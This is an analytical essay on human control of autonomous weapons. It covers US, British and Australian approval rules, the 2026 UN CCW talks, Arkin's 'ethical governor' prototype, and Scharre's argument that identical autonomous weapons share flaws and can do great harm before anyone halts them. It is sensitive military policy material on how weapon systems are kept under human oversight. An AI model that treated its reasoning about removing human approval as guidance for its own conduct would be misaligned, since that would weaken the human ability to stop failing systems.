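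The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but the directive sets no expiration date for the waiver.

### Australia's system of control and Britain's JSP 936

Australia proposed a broader approach to approval in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper describes a "system of control" that begins with law and policy and continues through design, testing, training, the choice of weapons for a deployment, the rules for using them and a review after the attack. On this view, no single stage has to provide all the human control. For example, an engineer can control the weapon by limiting its sensors, and a commander can do so by deciding not to deploy it.

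The idea fits the evidence from Afghanistan, where better planning reduced civilian casualties. Its weakness is that each stage can be carried out properly without anyone being able to stop a particular attack, which is in line with Grounded Curiosity's objection to relying on earlier control. The system also mostly describes what a careful force already does with ordinary weapons, and it sets no minimum for what a person must know or be able to do during an engagement.

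Several layers of checks also give less protection if the same mistake affects them all. If five independent checks each catch 80% of errors, about 1 error in 3,000 gets through. If all five rely on the same outdated database, as the planners and their software did before the Minab strike, 1 in 5 may get through. A force that adopts Australia's approach should therefore ask where each check gets its information.

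The British defence ministry published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence and turns general principles, such as reliability and human responsibility, into duties for the teams that build and use a system. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. Teams must manage those risks from planning until they retire the system.

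The American review applies to weapons that can select and attack targets, while the British rules apply to systems that use AI. The American directive seems to leave out targeting software like Maven, which is not itself a weapon system in the usual sense, but JSP 936 would cover similar British software. JSP 936 would probably not cover an automatic gun that follows simple rules without AI. Both kinds of system can cause a mistaken attack, so a force would ideally review both. Neither country publishes enough test results for outsiders to compare how well the two sets of rules work.

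### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, adding a chapter that predicts the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. This forecast does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

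The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The newest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check how the warnings and the forecast fit together. Some targeting experts hope more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging conflicts for a person to review. Such a check might have found the school in Minab.

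In the June 5 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press. The president also ordered a new directive within 90 days. It does not seem to have appeared by late November, so nobody outside the government can say whether the testing requirements or the exemptions have changed.

A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This seems to conflict with the directive's 2023 text, which does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon.

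Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that phrase. An administration would find a law harder to rewrite in 90 days than a directive, although Senator Mike Rounds said a policy on AI may be outdated within six months.

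Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 revision and co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments, was less worried. He trusted the military to value reliable weapons, but saw an opportunity for Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they need tests because they have less direct experience of a failure that might happen once in 10,000 engagements.

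A report published on October 14 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some evidence about practice. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by NPR, gives the main results:

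| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The six who had identified risks may have looked harder than the other four, so their projects are not necessarily the worst. The answer on monitoring is more worrying, because a force that doesn't monitor a weapon cannot tell when the weapon needs retesting. Still, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The Pentagon set out the tenets in a 2021 memo and does not treat them as binding rules.

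The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten answers are weak evidence about all of them. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The officials were also describing their own projects, and the survey included no weapons tests.

The division that helps teach the guidelines received permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended fixing the shortage and clarifying the duties of the office that oversees AI policy. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22.

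### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block or weaken a text that most others support.

The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years drafting possible rules. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but left it unclear when anyone had to exercise that control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked whether the phrase allowed control before a weapon selects its target. If so, preset limits alone might satisfy the rule in some circumstances.

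The report the group adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment" instead, so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach the word to both. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but a United Nations transcript shows that it accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

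The group also removed words that matter for testing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. But the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report still covers measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and testers would have to supply much of that understanding.

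At the same meeting, Russia said each state should choose its own methods of human control. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the treaty, a majority of its members.

The review conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026, with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said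 that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had voted the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, to back a call for negotiations.

The talks have therefore produced no new duty to test controls. Even if the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, states would have to agree to it and join it. Until then, the existing law of war applies, and each government decides how much testing is enough.

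### Long reviews and quick fielding

Hegseth has argued that the Pentagon takes too long. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said war was changing faster than "the process to support it". His counter-drone guidance, which he has since corrected and reissued, is also meant to make the Pentagon act faster, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

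Delay can do harm. Two weeks before the attack at Dhahran, the Army received data that revealed the clock problem. Engineers had corrected the software before the Scud hit, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after. Testers could have found the error earlier by running the battery for 100 hours before the war, so the case also supports longer testing.

A rough calculation shows when testing is worth the wait. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save s lives a month, and testing it would take m months. There is a chance q that it has a serious fault which testing would find. Without testing, the fault would kill h people a month for T months before anyone noticed. Testing first saves more lives when

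q × h × T > s × m.

Suppose a weapon would save 2 lives a month and testing it would take 6 months, so waiting would lose 12 lives. If there is a 25% chance of a fault that would kill 1 person a month for a year, testing would save 3 lives on average, so the force should field the weapon now. If testing took only one month, waiting would lose 2 lives and the force should test first. It should also test first if the weapon is going to a quiet base where it would save one life every four months, because a six-month wait would then lose 1.5 lives on average. This example uses invented numbers to show why a single policy of speed or caution would not suit both a base under daily attack and a quiet one.

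They also show the value of making tests faster. A long approval process may not be thorough, since a file can wait months for a committee while nobody tests anything. Filling the seven vacant posts in the division that teaches the AI guidelines might shorten some reviews. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says that the project will try out an acquisition process that connects operators with developers and emphasises both rapid testing and rapid fielding. This could help if operators report failures and developers retest the weapon after each correction, but it could do harm if the tests are faster only because they include fewer trials, such as 30 instead of 300.

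The case for speed is strongest for weapons that defend bases and ships, but those are already largely exempt from the American senior review. If an operator-supervised anti-drone gun arrives late, the cause is probably ordinary purchasing, testing or parts shortages. Weakening the review would mostly speed up other weapons, including drones that search for targets on their own, for which a few months' delay is usually easier to accept.

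A force can also field a weapon early under tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. A new counter-drone gun could start in a mode that requires approval, at a base far from any air route, with a cap of two engagements. Testers would allow automatic fire or busier airspace only after trials in those conditions. Combat alone would not provide that evidence, because crews may never learn that a drone they shot down was a friendly one. A commander under attack may want to lift the limits before the trials are finished, so the plan should name who may lift them and what test results that person must have seen.

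## Preset limits or human judgement: the arguments

A commander who lifts a weapon's limits in the middle of an attack assumes that the people on the spot know better than the planners did a month earlier, and is sometimes right. Supporters of preset limits and supporters of human judgement disagree mostly about a few factual claims, which are true in some kinds of combat but not in others.

### Attacks that outrun people

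The simplest argument for preset limits is about speed:

1. Some attacks arrive before a person can judge them.
2. Letting them through kills people.
3. Software that follows a rule written beforehand can respond in time.

If all this is true, a force should write the rule beforehand and let the software apply it.

Hardly anyone denies that some attacks, such as CNA's example of supersonic missiles that skim the sea, arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre notes that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire without waiting for approval. It is less clear how many attacks leave too little time for approval, and earlier radar warning reduces that number. Scharre also points out that attackers on foot move so slowly that the time a defender spends approving a shot hardly matters, which leaves little reason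 to let a machine shoot at people on its own.

Software fast enough to respond in time to a real attack responds just as quickly to a false alarm. If both sides use such software, their machines can also trigger each other. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to each other's sales. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre notes that nobody can call a time-out in a war. A supporter of preset limits can reply that shooting down a missile gives the enemy's machines little to react to. That seems right, so the need for speed is a much better argument for automatic interception than for automatic retaliation against whoever fired.

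### Fear, anger and the better-than-human standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, makes a more ambitious argument that starts from the failings of soldiers:

1. Soldiers under stress misjudge targets and sometimes break the laws of war.
2. A machine need not feel fear or anger, or protect itself.
3. Engineers can put the laws of war into software.
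4. If the machine then breaks the law less often than soldiers do, using it saves civilians, even if it is imperfect.

To support the claim about soldiers, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants. And 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. These figures mostly measure mistreatment and unwillingness to report it, and don't show how often frightened soldiers shoot the wrong person.

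In one of CNA's cases, from Afghanistan in February 2010, American snipers saw a man climb out of a ditch a few minutes after a bomb and a gunfight. He was holding something that looked like a weapon, and they shot him dead. The Afghan police with them then realised that he was a local farmer.

Arkin's best argument is that a robot can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, because the delay endangers only the robot, whereas a soldier who waits that long may die. But this is true only when the robot is alone. If it is guarding a ship or a base, waiting puts the people there at risk, and those are the cases in which forces most want automatic weapons.

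Arkin also expects machines to avoid scenario fulfillment, a suspected cause of the false reports on the *Vincennes*. Perhaps they can, but removing fear removes only one cause of misjudgement. Patriot software, which cannot feel stress, still labelled a British Tornado as a missile.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) denies that killing fewer civilians is enough to make a case for using the machine. He objects that this reasoning counts only consequences. He thinks people owe even their enemies a kind of respect, which they fail to show when they let a robot choose whom to kill. He admits that this objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow still considers convention enough to justify a ban, but his concession is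 a large one, because every weapon that exists today needs a commander to send it out.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Putting the laws of war into software would have real attractions. Lawyers can read a rule before anyone uses it, testers can try it ten thousand times, and the software applies it in the same way at the end of a night shift. Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army Research Office, built a prototype called the ethical governor. (The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine running within safe bounds.)

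The governor sits between the part of a drone's computer that proposes attacks and the weapons themselves. It puts each proposed attack through four steps:

1. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, such as the bans on attacking hospitals, cultural sites and anything outside the mission area.
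3. It blocks the attack unless at least one rule of engagement requires it. An attack that is merely allowed does not go ahead.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm within the level a table permits for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The laboratory tried this on a simulated drone with four missiles and two bombs. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it was free to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and allowed the strike, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

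The prototype showed that software can apply rules like these once it has the facts. But the simulation supplied those facts, including which figures were soldiers and which building was a hospital, so the tests didn't measure how often a real drone would get them right. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

The software tried the most effective weapon first and stopped as soon as it found a release point with an acceptable level of harm, so it did not check whether a smaller weapon would spare the taxi. With the test's invented figures, the bomb endangered civilians up to about 600 metres away and a missile only up to about 6 metres, but the missile had a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The search also covered only weapons and release points, so it did not include the option of waiting for the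 taxi to leave. A programmer could fix both problems once someone had noticed them.

The levels of permitted harm were also invented. In real use, an officer would have to decide how important the convoy was and how much civilian harm that justified. This is the hardest part of the judgement, and an officer using the governor would still have to make it, only earlier.

It is unclear whether any of this will reach a real weapon. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, and that researchers get "little or no feedback" after they hand in a project.

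### What the rules leave out

Planners can't foresee every case. Sparrow mentions old tanks parked in playgrounds for children to climb on, and places where men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Either is easy to write into a rule once somebody has thought of it. The usual reply is to forbid attacks on anything the rules don't cover, so that in an unforeseen case the force loses a target but no civilian dies. This works when the software can detect that a case is unforeseen, but a tank in a playground fits the description of a tank, so the software would treat it as a case the rules already cover.

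Following the rules may also be too low a standard. CNA cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but could not anticipate drivers who broke them. Those cars are long out of date, but a force could make a similar mistake if it checked only that its weapon complied with the law, without counting how many of the wrong people it hit.

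Some legal terms are hard to turn into numbers. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Sparrow points out that whether an attack is proportionate depends on its purpose, what other weapons or methods are available, and whether the force will get another chance. For example, destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage on the night an enemy column has to cross it, but almost none the next day.

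If the preset limit is zero, the software blocks every attack estimated to cause any civilian harm, and people rarely have to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The force gives up some lawful attacks, and the estimates can still be wrong, but a zero limit seems much safer than a table of permitted civilian deaths.

An enemy can also learn the rules and exploit them. If a drone never attacks in cemeteries, the enemy will meet there. Human crews who obey the law have the same problem with hospitals, because the Geneva Conventions are public. With software, however, an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one copy can use it against every copy, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. A force can change its thresholds often and keep them secret, but secret rules are harder for outsiders to review, and review was one of the reasons for preferring rules.

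### What people notice

The case for human judgement during the engagement starts from the same gaps in the plan:

1. Every plan leaves something out.
2. A person watching the attack can notice what is missing.
3. That person can refuse to go on, and others can hold them responsible for the choice.

Scharre gives two good examples of noticing. On April 17, 1999, an American F-15E crew was steering a bomb by camera towards a reported radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

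On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Planners had written no rule about how many missiles would make a believable first strike, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

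But people remember such cases because they ended well. At the UN talks in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would fail to notice that a supposed fighter was mentally ill. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to be a threat and learned only afterwards that they were mentally ill. A person on the scene might notice the illness but won't always do so.

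That person needs time. The F-15E crew could act with three seconds left because they had been watching the target and steering the bomb all along. Someone who had just looked up from another screen would probably have hit the church.

Human operators also need the right information. Near Basra on March 28, 2003, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was the panel that marks friendly forces. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that there were no friendly forces nearby. The pilots decided the orange panels were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

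Finally, the person needs some independence from the machine they are checking. Suppose, adapting an example from Davidovic, that a radar measures a lorry at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures one at 38. Software may reasonably conclude that this is a single lorry and show the operator one track. If there were two lorries, the operator would not see the second and would have no reason to question the track. But the operator could still look at the raw camera picture of the lorry they are about to destroy, and a force that wants a real check should provide it.

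### Refusal and blame

People can refuse an order that makes no sense. Scharre observes that troops who heard "attack friendly forces" on the radio would probably take it for an enemy trick, while a weapon would carry out any order its software accepted. Arkin's governor would partly solve this, because it would refuse a forbidden attack however senior the officer who ordered it. But people can change its rules, and in Arkin's design it takes two people with keys to change the part that contains the laws of war. A government planning a massacre would then need the consent of two key-holders instead of hundreds of soldiers. Soldiers have often gone along with massacres, so the chance that they will refuse is weak protection, but a government would find it hard to remove that protection all at once.

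Supporters of human approval argue that someone should answer for a wrongful attack, and that a person who approved it can, whereas punishing a machine is pointless. One objection is that the commander who set the limits, or the engineer who built the weapon, can answer for the attack too. Supporters reply that these people acted too long before the attack and knew too little about it. But CNA notes that only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes under the law of war. An honest mistake may therefore leave nobody guilty of a crime, whether a planner or the soldier who fires makes it, so the two designs differ less in criminal guilt than people tend to assume.

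People may also blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for such a failure, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but she had not designed her job, which consisted of waiting for a rare failure.

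An operator who has one second to act and a wrong label on the screen is in a worse position than that driver. A fair test is whether a competent colleague with the same screen and the same amount of time could have stopped the attack. If not, the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the mode, the workload and the equipment. Including an operator just to have someone to blame does not make people near the target any safer.

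### A hundred weapons with the same flaw

Scharre's own argument is about operational risk, and it is probably the best reason to keep a person involved even if people make more mistakes than machines. It has three premises:

1. Complex software will fail sooner or later, in ways that tests did not reveal.
2. Identical weapons share their flaws, while people tend to make different mistakes.
3. With nobody to stop it, a failing weapon can go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

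Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon has greater "damage potential", meaning the harm it can do before somebody corrects it, than a similar weapon that waits for approval, even if the autonomous weapon fails less often. He imagines the same faulty radar-seeking sensor in four weapons. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has picked, and if it goes wrong, the pilot can decline to fire the next one. An Israeli Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it has more time to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once. A reusable drone that needs approval to fire risks one missile at a time, while one that doesn't can fire every missile it carries before anyone intervenes.

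Shared flaws make this worse, as an example with invented numbers (not Scharre's) shows. A force sends out 100 identical weapons to make one attack each, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. On average, one attack goes wrong whether the errors are independent or fully shared, but if they are fully shared, either all the weapons err or none do.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
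|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 5 | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

With shared errors, the force has about a 61% chance of completing 50 such missions without a mistake. It might well conclude that the weapon is safe and then make 100 wrong attacks in one day.

Suppose a commander halts the mission after five wrong attacks. With shared errors, the chance of failure is still 1%, but a failure now means five wrong attacks, and the average falls from 1 to 0.05. With independent errors, the commander almost never has to halt the mission, and the average stays at about 1. A halt is much more useful against shared errors because the first few give warning of the rest.

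The halt works only if the weapons attack one after another, somebody can see what they hit and the order to stop gets through. Suppose the commander needs two minutes from the first wrong attack to recognise the mistake and stop the others. If a weapon attacks every 10 seconds, about a dozen will have attacked by then. To stop after five, the force has to space the attacks at least 24 seconds apart. If all 100 weapons strike at once, the halt prevents none of the attacks. If the commander manages to stop the attacks after five only nine times out of ten, the average is 0.145 wrong attacks, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100.

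A plan can meet these conditions even without a radio link. For example, a force could send five of its 100 weapons and keep the other 95 on the ground until somebody has checked the results. This would make the attack slower and less of a surprise.

The premise about people is open to challenge, because people who receive the same false report can repeat an error much as copies of a program do. At Nasiriyah in Iraq, on March 23, 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines at least eight times over some 20 minutes and killed at least 10 of them, according to CNA. The pilots had heard, wrongly, that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. In this case, though, somebody eventually suspected friendly fire and stopped the attacks.

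Identical machines do not always fail together, either. The computers in eight F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, but 100 weapons scattered over different terrain might not all meet the conditions that trigger a flaw. Most real forces would fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

It is harder to decide how many extra ordinary mistakes a force should accept to avoid a rare disaster. Suppose weapons with human approval err independently and average 3 wrong attacks per 100, compared with 1 for the autonomous weapons with a fully shared flaw and no halt. Human approval is then better only if 100 wrong attacks at once are more than three times as bad as 100 spread over several years. That is probably not true of attacks on empty lorries, but it easily could be for attacks on friendly aircraft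 or on targets in a neighbouring country during a crisis.

In practice, nobody would know that the chance was 1%. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 (working engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (managers). In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Which decisions can come early

Few people defend either extreme, so in practice they disagree about which decisions a force should make early and which it should leave until the attack. A force can safely make a decision early if little is likely to happen before the attack that would change it. For example, planners can decide in advance that a drone may attack radars, must stay on one side of a border and must never strike a certain hospital. A decision should wait if it depends on who is standing near the target, whether the enemy is surrendering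 or whether the attack still serves its purpose. But somebody must have the time and information to make it then, or it will not be made.

The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, divides the work between a computer and an operator. The computer tracks the target, aims the gun and marks off a sector around each friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre treats this as a model for other weapons because the machine does the precise work and a person checks between one shot and the next.

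How far other weapons can copy this example depends on the situation. The less time there is, the more a force has to decide beforehand. Where harmless things resemble targets, there is more reason for a person to check shortly before the attack, or else for much narrower rules. Reversible steps are good candidates for automation, since a radar that turns the wrong way can turn back and a wrongly launched decoy wastes only the decoy. The greater the possible harm, including harm from every copy of the weapon that might fail at once, the stronger the case for having a person who can stop the weapon.

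These considerations can conflict. If fast missiles may come from the direction of a busy air route, the system needs to fire automatically because time is short, but the air traffic is a reason to have a person decide. No division of labour between person and machine makes this situation safe, and the commander would do better to move the ship or get earlier warning.

| | Missile attack on a ship at sea | Strike on a lorry in a town |
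|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds, or about a minute | Usually minutes or hours |
| Clutter | Low in open ocean, high near an air route | High |
| Reversibility | Low for interceptors, high for jamming and decoys | High until the last seconds, if the crew can steer the bomb away |
| Harm from a wrong attack | The people in an aircraft, and perhaps a war | People in the street and in nearby homes |
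| Harm from holding fire | Many of the ship's crew | Whatever the lorry would have done |

### Defending a ship

In open ocean, a ship's defences should rely mainly on preset limits. The captain can leave jamming and decoys on automatic, and allow automatic interception only of objects that are very low, very fast and closing on the ship, because airliners don't fly that way. Slower or higher aircraft leave more time, so a person can approve each shot at them. The captain should switch the automatic mode on only when there is evidence of an attack, and off again once the danger has passed.

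Several ships in a group may run the same software, so they could all mistake the same returning jet for a threat and fire at it together. The group could let only the ship nearest the threat fire automatically and require approval on the others. This would work poorly against 30 missiles at once, so the plan should state when the restriction ends. Because the crews are on board, they can also cut the power to a weapon that does not respond to its controls, which the distant operator of a drone cannot do.

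The answer changes in a crisis before fighting has begun. The missile is just as fast, but shooting down another country's aircraft by mistake might start the war the ship was there to prevent. A captain in that position should set narrower criteria for firing automatically, even though this leaves the crew somewhat less safe.

### A strike in a town

Consider a lorry loaded with rockets, parked in a courtyard surrounded by homes. Before the strike, planners can check the address against recent images, choose the smallest warhead that will destroy the lorry, put the nearby school on the no-strike list and pick an empty lot into which the crew can steer the bomb at the last moment. But they can't know who will be in the courtyard when the bomb hits. Somebody has to watch the courtyard until impact, with a working link to the bomb and the authority to call off the strike. If the link fails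 more than a few seconds before impact, the bomb should go into the empty lot.

Sparrow judged in 2016 that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in towns was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, which answers part of his case, but cameras cannot detect the political context that he argued often determines who is a combatant. He also thought that confining such weapons to narrow settings would make the problem much easier, and the open ocean is one such setting.

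Urgency narrows the gap between the two cases less than one might expect. If the crew in the courtyard starts raising the rockets and will fire at another town in two minutes, holding back becomes far more dangerous, but an officer still has time to look at one courtyard. If 20 lorries did this at once, a single officer would have six seconds for each. The force would need more officers or would have to let some of the rockets be launched. Drones that chose their own targets would be quicker, but if their software mistook one water tanker for a launcher, it might repeat the error in every street.
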